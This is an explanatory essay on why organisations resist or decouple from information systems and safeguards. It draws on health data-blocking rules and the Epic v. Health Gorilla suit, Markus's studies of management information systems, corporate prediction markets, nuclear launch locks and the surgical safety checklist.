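For years the law had little force. According to Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over*, the rules did not apply until April 2021. The health department's inspector general could not fine anyone until September 2023, and penalties for providers followed in 2024. In September 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the department to put resources into active enforcement. In February 2026, more than nine years after the act, the department sent the first notices to developers, asking them to explain possible breaches of the certification rules.

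By the summer of 2026 the government had not publicly penalised anybody. Later legal bulletins describe investigations and further notices but no fine. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the inspector general's investigations were under way that autumn. These stay confidential until they end, so penalties may still follow. The department had also proposed to narrow some of the exceptions. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 dropped those changes and removed documentation requirements for AI tools.

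Hospitals report much less information blocking than they did when the rules took effect, despite the lack of penalties. ONC has tracked this through the American Hospital Association's surveys of hospital leaders, who report whether they have sometimes or often seen possible information blocking by others.

| Hospitals that perceived possible blocking by | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
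| Healthcare providers | 36% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Developers of certified software | 17% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| State, regional or local exchanges | 19% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| National networks | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Any of these | 42% | 32% | 27% | 19% |

The drop for providers between 2021 and 2022 is suspect because the survey moved them from a list of possible blockers into a separate question. The figures from 2022 onwards are easier to compare, and they still fall clearly for everyone except providers.

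Fear of fines does not explain these figures well. Most of the fall in perceived blocking by developers had happened by the 2023 survey, which closed in August, a month before the inspector general could fine them. Perceived blocking by providers rose slightly after the government introduced penalties for providers. Developers may have changed their behaviour in advance, and some organisations presumably obey a law because it is the law. Better technology could also have produced the fall. Adler-Milstein and Jha had a comparison group for the subsidies, but ONC had no hospitals outside the ban to compare with, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement the ban caused. The answers are also only the perceptions of hospitals, which are themselves subject to the ban.

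The decline was greater for open refusals than for high prices. The share of hospitals that saw other providers refuse to exchange information fell from 26% to 6%, while the share that complained about developers' prices fell from 28% to 22%. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a developer can defend a high fee as the cost of doing the work.

### Who gets the blame

People can report suspected information blocking to the government through a website. The government had received 1,792 claims by early April 2026, according to ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). Of these, 1,407 named a healthcare provider, 293 a developer of certified software and 19 a network or exchange. The people who ran exchanges had put more of the blame on vendors.

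The difference probably comes from who complained. Patients made 1,096 of the claims, and a patient who can't get her record deals with the hospital's front desk and never sees its contract with the vendor. There are also far more providers than vendors to complain about. So the count is poor evidence that hospitals block more information than software companies do.

Complaints have risen quickly. ONC counted 274 claims in early 2022, and the website had logged more than 2,500 submissions of all kinds by the end of July 2026. Blocking has not necessarily become more common, since the government had publicly urged people to report it, and ONC stresses that a claim is only an allegation. According to Compliance Today (2026), the factors the inspector general considers when choosing cases include long duration, financial loss to health programmes and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. A patient's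 three-week wait for a copy of her scan may therefore not be a priority.

### TEFCA and the case for gatekeepers

The federal government has also tried to make sharing easier. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) connects approved networks under one set of rules, so that a provider in one network can request a patient's records from providers in the others. Joining is voluntary under federal law.

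The total number of records exchanged through TEFCA rose from about 10 million in January 2025 to nearly 500 million in February 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA reaches 500M health records exchanged*. Mondaq's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny Of Health Information Sharing* reports that it had passed 1 billion by June. We do not know how many of these records a doctor opened or how many patients benefited. The totals also include records sent to anyone who successfully posed as a doctor.

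Hospitals and vendors have long said that they limit access to protect patients. This defence got its most prominent test in January 2026, when Epic, three health systems and the health IT supplier OCHIN filed a lawsuit. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, one of the networks approved under TEFCA. Such a network has to check that its clients really treat patients, because a hospital that receives a request through it usually has no other way of knowing.

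Epic (2026) alleges that Health Gorilla enabled several companies to obtain nearly 300,000 records from Epic's customers through TEFCA and an older framework, Carequality. Epic says the companies claimed to need the records for treatment, then marketed them to lawyers looking for clients. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that one defendant, RavillaMed, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, but sent back far fewer than a practice with real patients would. Epic also alleges that some defendants hid behind shell companies and fictitious websites.

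Health Gorilla (2026) rejects all of this. It says it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of the allegations, and it accuses "dominant incumbents" of putting up barriers to make money from exchange themselves. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. Another defendant, LlamaLab (2026), also denies the claims and calls Epic a gatekeeper protecting its dominance. LlamaLab says it does not belong to either framework, and that Epic began the networks' own dispute process and then abandoned it.

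In March, one company, Health Gorilla's client GuardDog Telehealth, agreed to a judgment in which it accepted that it had requested patient data improperly. GuardDog said it had meant to manage chronic illness but that this "did not happen", and that its business became summarising medical records and passing them to law firms. It said it had thought this was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. The claim about Health Gorilla deserves caution, because the agreement would release GuardDog from the lawsuit and Health Gorilla disputes its account. The judgment still needed a judge's approval.

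Another part of the case has ended. Epic had accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that Epic had dropped these claims. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. At that point there was no finding against Health Gorilla.

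GuardDog's admission shows that the danger is real. A company with no patients obtained medical records by claiming to treat the patients they belonged to, and a suspicious hospital or vendor could have protected those patients by refusing. But the Cures Act already lets a provider refuse to share records to protect privacy, if it meets the conditions. The danger therefore does not justify high export fees or poor links to rival software, which also hinder honest doctors.

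Epic is not a neutral party either. Texas sued the company in December 2025, alleging that it monopolises the market for electronic records (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). This too is only an allegation, but a company that sells record systems gains when outsiders, honest or not, have difficulty getting the records.

An organization without that interest could do the vetting. More than 75 health systems have asked for independent checks on who joins the networks and for fraud monitoring. In 2026 ONC hired Alliance Global Tech as TEFCA's new auditor. Critics noted that the firm had little background in health IT, while its supporters thought an outsider was more likely to be neutral. If the checks work, hospitals will have less reason to fear requests from companies like GuardDog, but they could still lose money when a patient takes her record to a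 competitor.

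## Why do people resist a system that works?

American hospitals that withhold records may be trying to keep their patients. But people also fight over data inside a single company, where no customers are at stake and the same owners profit either way. In the 1970s, M. Lynne Markus studied two manufacturers that had each installed a management information system, software that turns figures from everyday operations into reports for managers. In each company, one group of employees was pleased with the system and another spent years working around it.

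Markus published the better-known case in 1983 in *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, where she used it to compare three explanations of resistance. In the first, the cause is the users, who may dislike change or be bad with computers. In the second, it is the system, which may be slow or badly designed. Markus preferred the third, which she called interaction theory, in which resistance comes from how a system's design fits the organisation around it. In her version, people resist a system that would take power from them, where power means the ability to get one's way when others object.

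Each explanation implies a different remedy, so a manager could in principle tell them apart by trying the remedies one at a time.

| Cause of the resistance | If managers retrain the users | If engineers repair the software | If the losers get control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the users | It ends | It continues | It continues |
| Faults in the system | It continues | It ends | It continues |
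| Loss of power | It continues | It continues | It ends |

Managers seldom run such a clean experiment, but one company Markus studied came close. It fixed most of the software but did not change who controlled the data.

### The accountants' ledgers

The Golden Triangle Corporation (GTC) made chemicals and energy products and had sales of more than $3 billion. Each division had its own accountants, who reported to the division's manager. Corporate accountants at head office combined the divisions' figures, but their only authority over the divisional accountants was to issue "broad policy guidelines". Then head office introduced its Financial Information System (FIS). *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, an earlier working paper (Markus, 1980), compares who controlled which data before and after FIS.

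| | Before FIS | After FIS |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each transaction | Divisions kept it however they liked | One database, controlled by corporate accountants |
| Summary of a division's results | Divisional accountants wrote it | FIS produced it and sent it to both groups |
| What head office could see | The summary | Any transaction, at any time |
| Who typed in the data | Divisional accountants | Divisional accountants, using a 24-digit code |

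Divisional accountants could once explain an unusual month's figures before anyone else saw them. Under FIS, they lost that chance but still had to enter the data.

The system was designed this way on purpose. GTC had created the corporate accounting group after a merger in 1967. Its head, Howard, got all his figures through Spade, the controller of the chemical divisions, and the two were on bad terms. One corporate accountant told Markus that Howard wanted "a better way of ferreting out how the knaves were doing". In 1972 Howard's staff bought a software package that kept separate data for each division, as the existing arrangement did. They spent more than two years modifying it, and replaced the divisional databases with a single corporate one. They did not ask divisional accountants for anything until 1974, when they needed help setting up the database.

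The largest division started using FIS in January 1975. That October one of its accountants complained in a memo that FIS had brought no benefit except more detailed information. All the major divisions had joined by the end of the year. Joining was officially voluntary, but a division that waited had to supply the same information by hand. One division kept its old manual ledgers alongside FIS for two years, until somebody took them away. Keeping both doubled its recording work. The two sets of books often disagreed, and the division always insisted that the ledgers were right.

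FIS did have serious faults. It often broke down, and reports came late although the monthly deadlines stayed the same. An accountant could wait a week to learn that FIS did not recognise an account, and then had to reconstruct the original transactions. Two task forces investigated, and by March 1978 GTC had fixed most of the problems. It had moved FIS to a larger computer and simplified data entry.

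A year later, Markus found that divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted FIS for balance sheets and taxes, but still opposed using it to report the profit on each product. If the faults had caused the resistance, it should have faded by then. She concluded that the technical complaints were secondary, and that the accountants were defending their control over how management judged their divisions.

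The duplicate ledgers don't help much in choosing between the explanations. The division probably lost them before the repairs were finished, and an accountant who expects a new system to break down has good reason to keep a second set of books. The complaints after March 1978 are better evidence for the power explanation, although GTC still had not fixed everything by then. One complaint was that to get profit reports out of FIS, accountants would have to enter every transaction under one of a thousand commodity codes, while the division's own system already produced the reports with no extra work. The accountants may have been guarding their profit figures, or they may just have wanted to avoid the extra data entry.

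### Who resists, and how strongly

Markus made several predictions that apply beyond GTC:

- People who lose control of data will resist, even if they get access to more data in return.
- A group that loses a monopoly on some information will resist, while those who depended on it for that information will be pleased.
- A group will resist a system that exposes its performance to others who want to influence it.
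- Resistance will be stronger the larger the loss and the more it matters to the loser. It will be weaker if the power goes to a superior, whose authority people tend to accept, than if it goes to someone of equal rank.

Some people who lose out will not resist, because they do not notice the loss or think that objecting would harm them. At GTC the gains went to corporate accountants, who were not the divisional accountants' bosses, so the theory predicts strong resistance from the divisional accountants. It would also predict some resistance from the English GPs who had to upload their patients' data for the Summary Care Record.

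In her other case, described in *Implementation Politics*, Markus (1981) compares two plants in a division of a manufacturer called JHM, which introduced the same production planning system, 3PA, at both. The Athens plant cast metal aircraft parts and scrapped about 40% of them, so it rarely met the deadlines it had promised to the Capital City plant, which finished the parts. 3PA would let both Capital City and division headquarters see Athens's actual progress. Capital City was using the first part of the system by early 1976. Athens kept using its own system and entered data into 3PA only to satisfy headquarters.

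This comparison counts against the rival explanations. The engineers had based the new inventory system on the one Athens was already using without complaint. The Athens plant had also been ahead of Capital City in computing, so its people were not bad with computers. The division had invited both plants to help design the system at two-day meetings every month for a year, but the Athens representatives mostly hung back. Markus thinks people take up such an offer only if they expect to influence the result, so failing to participate can have the same cause as resisting later.

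Her theory explains the end of the story less well. In early 1979 some production controllers at Athens, who decided what the plant would make and when, started using 3PA's schedules. Headquarters credited its own pressure, most recently from a manager known as "the fixer". Markus points out that business had picked up and the controllers could no longer keep all the schedules in their heads. Those with the most products used 3PA the most. She argues that the system gave them power by helping them cope. But we would see the same pattern if busy controllers had simply found the software useful.

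### Extra work for someone else's benefit

In his 1988 paper *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin argued that software for groups often fails because the people who have to do extra work are not the people who benefit. This explanation does not depend on a struggle for power. One of his examples was the electronic calendar that finds a free time for a meeting. It saves time for whoever calls the meeting, usually a manager, but only if everyone else keeps their calendar up to date.

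Suppose a manager saves four hours a week this way, and each of nine colleagues spends 20 minutes a week on a calendar they would not otherwise keep. The team gains an hour a week overall, but nine of its ten members lose time. If a few of them stop updating the calendar, it will show them as free when they are busy, and the manager will no longer save time either.

Grudin's remedy is to remove the extra work or give the people who do it something in return. Athens came close to testing this in 1978, when a programmer, on instructions from headquarters, arranged for the plant's inventory data to go straight into the new database and from there into its old programs. The controllers kept their familiar reports and hardly noticed the difference. Headquarters now had the figures that Athens supposedly wanted to hide, yet Markus reports no attempt to undo the arrangement, which favours Grudin's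 account. Athens still refused to use the schedules, and Markus treats this as more of the same resistance. But while business was slow, the schedules were also extra work that did little for the people doing it.

GTC had the same mismatch. The divisions did all the data entry, while the corporate accountants no longer had to combine the accounts by hand and also got automatic tax accounting. But distrust of FIS or a wish to keep its own books explains better than Grudin's argument why the division with the ledgers chose to do twice the work.

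A mismatch need not be permanent. In 1995 Grudin and Leysia Palen described two large technology companies where shared calendars had become widespread without orders from management. The software had improved, and once most colleagues kept a calendar, the rest felt pressure to keep one too.

### How far to trust the theory

Markus described her two cases as "little more than suggestive". She reconstructed them from interviews and company documents, largely after the events, when she already knew who had resisted, which made it much easier to find a loss of power that fit. For 3PA, she first predicted that both plants would resist slightly because headquarters would gain control over them, then changed the prediction for Capital City because that plant would gain an advantage over Athens.

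The managers at JHM had no such hindsight. They wrongly expected trouble from Capital City, where a production controller named Oscar had kept all the numbers in his head for twenty years. Oscar was worried too, until he realised that he would be entering the data. He showed Markus a figure on the system and said, "I know that 500 is really a 100." A system that seems to take away someone's control may not do so if that person still supplies the numbers.

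The theory also becomes hard to refute if any complaint can count as a defence of power. In her 1981 paper, Markus lists three ways a system can threaten power: by changing who controls information, by changing who evaluates whom, and by what it symbolises. Most objections will fit at least one of these. The Athens controllers said the schedules were useless because the inventory figures were wrong and the plant had nobody to correct them. Markus interprets this as an objection to what 3PA symbolised, which was a promise of good inventory management without the means to achieve it. But the controllers may simply have been right, since the plant had laid off 500 people a few years earlier and had cut the jobs of those who maintained the inventory records.

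Later researchers cited the theory far more often than they tested it. *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006) examined 307 publications that cited the 1983 paper. Of these, 78.8% mentioned it only in passing and 13 made it central to their argument. Few challenged the model or tried to extend it. Some cited it for claims it did not make, such as that involving users always helps. Markus had warned that inviting people to discuss a decision already taken could increase their resistance. She had also written that resistance can protect an organisation from a harmful system. Markus co-wrote the review, so she was not a neutral judge of how others had treated her work.

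Hansen and colleagues name one notable exception, a 2005 study by Lapointe and Rivard that compared three hospitals introducing electronic records. Doctors at first objected to the system's features, and power became an issue later, when events upset the balance between doctors and other groups. Faulty software may therefore start resistance that continues because of a loss of power. This would fit GTC, where the complaints outlasted most of the faults.

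### Opposition without refusal

Athens never openly refused to use 3PA. When headquarters asked, the controllers said the system lacked a report they needed to decide which parts to ship. Headquarters added the report, but according to one of its staff, "it still wasn't enough!"

In *Information Systems and Organizational Change* (1981), the management scholar Peter Keen described how people covertly block a project. He called this counterimplementation, and drew on the political scientist Eugene Bardach's studies of how public programmes go wrong. Openly opposing a project that senior managers support is risky, so opponents find it safer to lie low and rely on inertia, or to keep the project so complicated and vaguely defined that nobody can finish it. They can also question the designers' standing, exploit how little outsiders know about the work, or add goals to the project until it collapses.

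People may do some of these things without wanting to stop a project. At JHM, headquarters wanted a system that would forecast profits. After a year of meetings, a design team led by Capital City proposed a far more ambitious manufacturing system that would take another two years. The division's accounting manager blamed bad communication, but Markus thinks the team hoped to substitute its own goals. Capital City was the plant that wanted the system, but its plan would still have delayed the forecasts.

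### When nobody objects

A project can also stall because it is nobody's job to finish it. *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure, save lives* (2026), the Lords Science and Technology Committee's summary of a 26 November report on personalised medicine and AI, finds that proven innovations too often remain in pilots. The committee blames unclear accountability and poor arrangements for funding and promoting innovation. It wants each NHS trust to have protected budgets for implementation and a named senior person responsible for innovation. It also wants the NHS to commission key innovations nationally and deliver them regionally, as it has with genomic medicine.

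Pritesh Mistry of the King's Fund told the committee in June why pilots can fail to lead to lasting adoption. According to the transcript, *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), many begin because somebody is interested and there is some money. Usually nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as success, or set aside money to continue the pilot if it succeeds. Such a pilot can do everything its designers hoped and still end when its funding runs out.

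Even an approved and funded treatment may not reach patients. Health Innovation North West Coast's *Accelerating NHS adoption of biological medicines* notes that these medicines also require specialist staff, pharmacy capacity and clinic space. Patients at a hospital that lacks these can go without the medicines even if the hospital does not oppose them.

Ben Bridgewater, who chairs the Health Innovation Network, a body that helps spread new treatments, described a case in which take-up was low partly for lack of money for the people doing the work. The government had made a deal with the drug company Novartis for inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering injection given every six months, but the drug was not a priority for hospitals, GPs or the local bodies that commission care. The network educated staff and built tools to find suitable patients, yet take-up remained disappointing. It accelerated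 sharply in Greater Manchester after a change in how GPs were paid for giving the drug. Grudin's explanation fits this case well, without assuming that anyone was defending their power.

Bridgewater's job is to promote innovations, and he may underestimate how often staff have sound reasons for ignoring one. Mistry told the committee that virtual wards, which treat patients at home as if they were in hospital, exist across the country but are two or three times as full in some regions as in others. He attributes the difference to how much each organisation changed its way of working. Some clinicians may also have thought their patients were better off in hospital.

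The opponents Keen describes rely on inertia, so a pilot that nobody owns can look just like one that somebody is quietly stopping. Giving the project an owner and a budget is one way to tell the difference. Bridgewater says that magnesium sulphate, which reduces the risk of cerebral palsy in premature babies, spread across almost the whole NHS once his network supported it. If a project that has both an owner and a budget still meets a new objection each time somebody deals with the last, as 3PA did at Athens, its managers should ask what the objectors stand to lose and whether they are right.

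## What if an institution's real purpose differs from its stated one?

The accountants and production controllers whom Markus studied worked around systems that their senior managers wanted. But senior managers also sometimes drop a tool that does what they have publicly asked for. One explanation is that the organisation declares one goal while its members' careers depend on another. A hospital that says it wants fewer misdiagnoses, for example, may pay its managers bonuses for short waiting times. A program that catches diagnostic errors but adds ten minutes to each visit would cost those managers their bonuses, so we would expect them to reject it, or to install it and let the doctors skip it.

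In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) applied this idea to organisations such as schools and hospitals, whose results are hard for outsiders to judge. These organisations win money and trust by having the departments, qualified staff and procedures that people expect, so they adopt these features whether or not the features work. But a rule written for every hospital will not suit every patient. A hospital that enforced it strictly would disrupt treatment and put its own failures on record, so it keeps the rule and lets staff work as they think best. Formally adopting a practice while everyday work goes on as before is called decoupling.

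"Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan wrote, meaning that a hospital counts its treatments and tries to ignore its cure rates. They also predicted that such organisations would minimise inspection. They did not consider this fraud, because staff who trust each other often make the work go well despite the rules, and accreditors and trustees also prefer not to look too closely. The theory applies less to a factory, whose customers can tell whether the product works.

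The economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on the motives of individuals. In his 2011 Cato Unbound essay *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, he asked why companies spend so much on forecasts and so little on checking them. He answered that people mostly value managers, academics and pundits for qualities other than accuracy, such as being impressive or inspiring, and that a record of their forecasts could make them seem less so.

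Meyer and Rowan's account predicts that a hospital will accept almost any respectable tool and then ignore it, while Hanson's predicts that managers will refuse a tool because it works.

### Prediction markets inside companies

Hanson's main example is the corporate prediction market, in which employees bet on questions that matter to their company. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a new product ships by 30 September and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. An engineer who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes up the price. A colleague who knows a supplier is late will sell. The price combines what both know, and neither has to give the boss bad news in a meeting. Most companies use play money and small prizes.

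These markets forecast fairly well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared them with in-house experts at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company, which an earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies as Koch Industries. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Company | What the market forecast | What they compared it with | Reduction in mean squared error |
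|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges that experts chose for the contracts | 27% |
| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | The company's official forecast | 26% |
| Koch | Economic statistics, in ranges | Ranges that experts chose | 8% |
| Koch | Economic statistics, above or below a threshold | Thresholds that experts chose | 9% |

A 26% reduction in squared error is a modest improvement. If Ford's expert typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 860. The Ford comparison rests on only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The statistical evidence from Google and Koch was much stronger, but the experts there were only setting up contracts and may not have tried very hard. Another Ford market, on whether focus groups would like new features such as an in-car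 vacuum cleaner, was badly over-optimistic in the two weeks that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study.

A method that beats the experts at little cost should be attractive, but Hanson pointed out that the companies in the study had discontinued their markets, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015). Koch's market was still running when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote their 2013 draft.

Hanson has tried to sell prediction markets to companies. He says they usually agree that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still turn him down. His explanation is that a manager with a large project needs a coalition of supporters, which a late forecast of failure might break up. If the project does fail, a record that respected colleagues doubted it makes the manager an easy scapegoat. In Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand*, Hanson adds that managers lose their usual excuse, that nobody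 could have foreseen the failure. They may also want staff to believe that a deadline is achievable but not certain, because people work hardest then, and an accurate market price can show that the deadline is hopeless.

Hanson promotes prediction markets, so he may prefer to think that companies reject them because they fear the truth, not because they don't need them. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle.

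Cowgill and Zitzewitz offer three possible reasons. First, chief executives may prefer that nobody can measure a project's quality until it reaches customers, which is close to Hanson's explanation. Second, the executives may already have known about the problems, so the market would only have discouraged everyone else. Third, employees who learn from a market that a major project is failing may hold inside information, and the company may then be legally required to restrict their share trading or tell shareholders early. Google kept its advertising revenue out of its market partly for this third reason.

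Google's experience does not fit Hanson's account very well. Its first prediction market, Prophit, opened in 2005 and covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior job. When traders gave poor odds of filling it, an executive joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing". Managers then changed their plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

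*The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) attributes the 2011 closure of Prophit, Google's prediction market, to legal and staffing problems. Its founders had hoped to open it to the public, but US gambling law prevented this. When their lobbying for an exemption stalled, they could not get engineers to work on it, and most of the team moved on. Gambling law cannot explain the general lack of interest, though. Slate Star Codex notes that forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where nobody bets money, are not subject to those rules and have also spread less than one might expect.

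Cost is a better explanation. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) argues that a market has to produce information worth more than the market costs, and Schwarz, who started Google's second market in 2020, agrees. He wrote and settled over a thousand questions in 18 months while doing another job. Having few traders isn't necessarily a problem, since Koch's markets showed almost no bias with only 57. But markets can also hurt morale because they turn many employees into losers, as Marginal Revolution's *Why don’t more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006) pointed out.

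A prediction market may also have little effect on decisions because its forecasts aren't the ones executives need. In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants predicted when Google would put one into Gmail and how large its next model would be. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's executives scrambled to respond. Schwarz realised that they would have wanted forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI instead. An executive could therefore have ignored his contest because the forecasts weren't useful, rather than to avoid the truth.

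Google's forecasting of its need for data centres is the closest example of a real purpose differing from a stated one. Guessing too high could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the managers responsible accepted that a prediction market would make the forecasts more accurate. But Google rewarded them for a process that other teams could follow, adjust and connect to their own systems. The forecasts also helped decide which parts of the company got scarce computing power. The project stalled without anyone needing to be vain or dishonest, because the managers had little to gain from greater accuracy and a market might have upset arrangements that hundreds of people relied on.

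Schwarz also met a plainer conflict at Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company. A vice-president told him that his forecasts of safety measures would help divisions understand each other's figures. The vice-president then said that this conflicted with his own division's aim of restricting such information.

Companies readily buy software that forecasts their sales, which suggests they don't fear accurate forecasts in general. Hanson could reply that this software is much less threatening because it need not reveal what colleagues think of the boss's project. Another objection is that competition should punish companies that ignore good forecasts. One reader of Econlib (2011) answered that every company has human managers, so if accurate forecasts threaten all of them, no rival will use such forecasts to gain an advantage. That answer is not fully convincing, because a new company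 with few projects to protect would have much less to fear.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In the 1960s President Kennedy's administration wanted coded locks, called permissive action links, on US nuclear weapons so that nobody could use a weapon without authority from above. According to War on the Rocks, someone has to enter the correct code before the warhead will arm. Kennedy's predecessor, Eisenhower, had worried more that an attack might leave no time to call Washington. He gave several commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in that case, according to Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog.

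A government with nuclear weapons wants them to go off whenever it orders and at no other time. A lock helps prevent a detonation without an order, but it can also prevent an ordered one, because the crew must receive the code before they can fire. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. If the codes were lost in the same attack, the surviving missiles would be useless, and an enemy who knew this would have more reason to strike first.

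Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for the Minuteman, the main US long-range nuclear missile. In early 2004 he asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on these missiles. Blair (2004) recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that McNamara was confident they had been in place. Blair, however, said that from 1962 to 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorised launches, and had set the secret code to eight zeros.

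The Air Force denied the story. After the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the Pentagon replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair, quoted by IFLScience, pointed to an unclassified manual for the missile, which told crews that "under normal conditions" the code switches would be set at 00000000.

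The manual does not settle whether the zeros were the real code. Crews may have kept the switches on zeros as a cyclist might with a combination lock, to hide the real code, and entered that code only when they needed it. In that case, the manual and the denial would both be accurate. The military also said that after a missile was enabled, two separate control centres had to order the launch, using codes that the crews did not keep there. So even if Blair was right about the zeros, they would not have been enough to launch a missile.

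Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. The Air Force was defending its reputation, and Blair had founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, an outside expert, reviewed Blair's information and agreed with his broader history. He said that Strategic Air Command had "generally resisted the introduction of technical safeguards" because they might make the weapons harder to use (quoted in Commonplace Facts, 2020). There is therefore better evidence that the command resisted safeguards than that it set the launch codes to zeros.

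If Blair was right about the zeros as well, the lock was a clear example of decoupling. Strategic Air Command had installed it, the defence secretary believed in it, and the crews worked as if it were not there. But guaranteed retaliation was official policy, so the command did not have a hidden purpose. Blair writes that successive presidents gave generals conditional authority to launch. The government had two stated aims, guaranteeing retaliation and preventing unauthorised launches, and the people who ran the missiles preferred the one they could practise. An exercise can show how quickly a crew can launch, but nobody can count the unauthorised launches a lock has prevented.

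### The surgical safety checklist

Unlike the generals, surgical teams have no obvious reason to oppose a safeguard for their patients. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. At set points, the team stops to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues had already tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, some rich and some poor, and published their results that year. They compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with patients who had surgery afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half, according to the summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

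Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. In Ontario, Canada, a policy called on every hospital to use it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked all the acute hospitals when they had adopted it, then used administrative records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after.

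| | Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Urbach and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, which introduced the list as part of the study | 101, under a provincial policy |
| Size | Just under 4,000 patients in each period | Over 100,000 procedures in each period |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | From 11% to 7% | From 3.86% to 3.82% |

The small fall in Ontario's death rate could easily have been chance. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death after adoption were between 20% lower and 3% higher. That range is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with anything close to the fall in the eight hospitals. The same proportional fall would have cut Ontario's rate to about 0.38%.

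Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance with the surgical checklist, some of them at 100%. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist at Harvard, said he thought this was unlikely. A nurse can tick the 19 boxes in a few seconds without anyone stopping to talk. If that was common, Ontario had adopted the checklist without using it, and we can't tell from the study whether the checklist works.

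Canadian doctors who had led the checklist's introduction went further in an article published by Longwoods. They objected to the study's methods as well as its conclusions, and feared that its publication would harm patients. One of them had traveled across the country helping hospitals start using the checklist, so he had a strong interest in its success, but he also knew better than most how hospitals had introduced it. Urbach's team titled its 2014 follow-up *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*, leaving both possibilities open.

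Poor compliance is not a complete explanation, because teams in the eight-hospital study also skipped some items. Patient Safety Solutions mentions a long-running debate over whether the list itself or a change in teamwork saved those patients. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the list, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have lowered their death rates. Their staff also knew that researchers were watching. In Ontario, however, three months may have been too short for teams to learn to use the list well.

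Observers in operating theatres could help decide between these explanations. If deaths fell where teams did the checks and stayed level where they only filled in the form, the problem would probably be how the checklist is used. If death rates were similar in both groups, the checklist itself would probably be weaker than the first study suggested. We cannot tell which is true from the hospitals' own compliance figures.

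Hanson's explanation fits this case poorly, since it is hard to see who in a hospital would gain from avoidable deaths, and Meyer and Rowan's fits better. Accreditation Canada, which assesses hospitals, made the checklist a "required organizational practice" in 2011, and a completed form is much easier to check than a conversation between a surgeon and a nurse. A hospital could have satisfied its assessors without changing how its staff worked, even if everyone there wanted the patients to live.

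### Testing for a real purpose

One can invent a hidden purpose to explain any failure. If a company closes its prediction market, a critic can say its managers were afraid of the truth. If it keeps the market, the critic can say they wanted to look modern, and if it keeps the market but ignores the prices, the critic can call that decoupling. An explanation that fits all three outcomes is not much use. To make it testable, researchers have to identify the real purpose from evidence other than the failure, preferably before anyone knows whether the tool will succeed.

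**What does the organisation reward?** Pay, promotions and budgets usually exist before a new tool arrives, so researchers can examine them without knowing whether the tool succeeded. At Google, they would have found that the data centre forecasters had little to gain from accuracy. The explanation predicts that the managers would adopt the same market if Google started paying them for accurate forecasts. If they still refused, cost or the quality of the market would be a better explanation.

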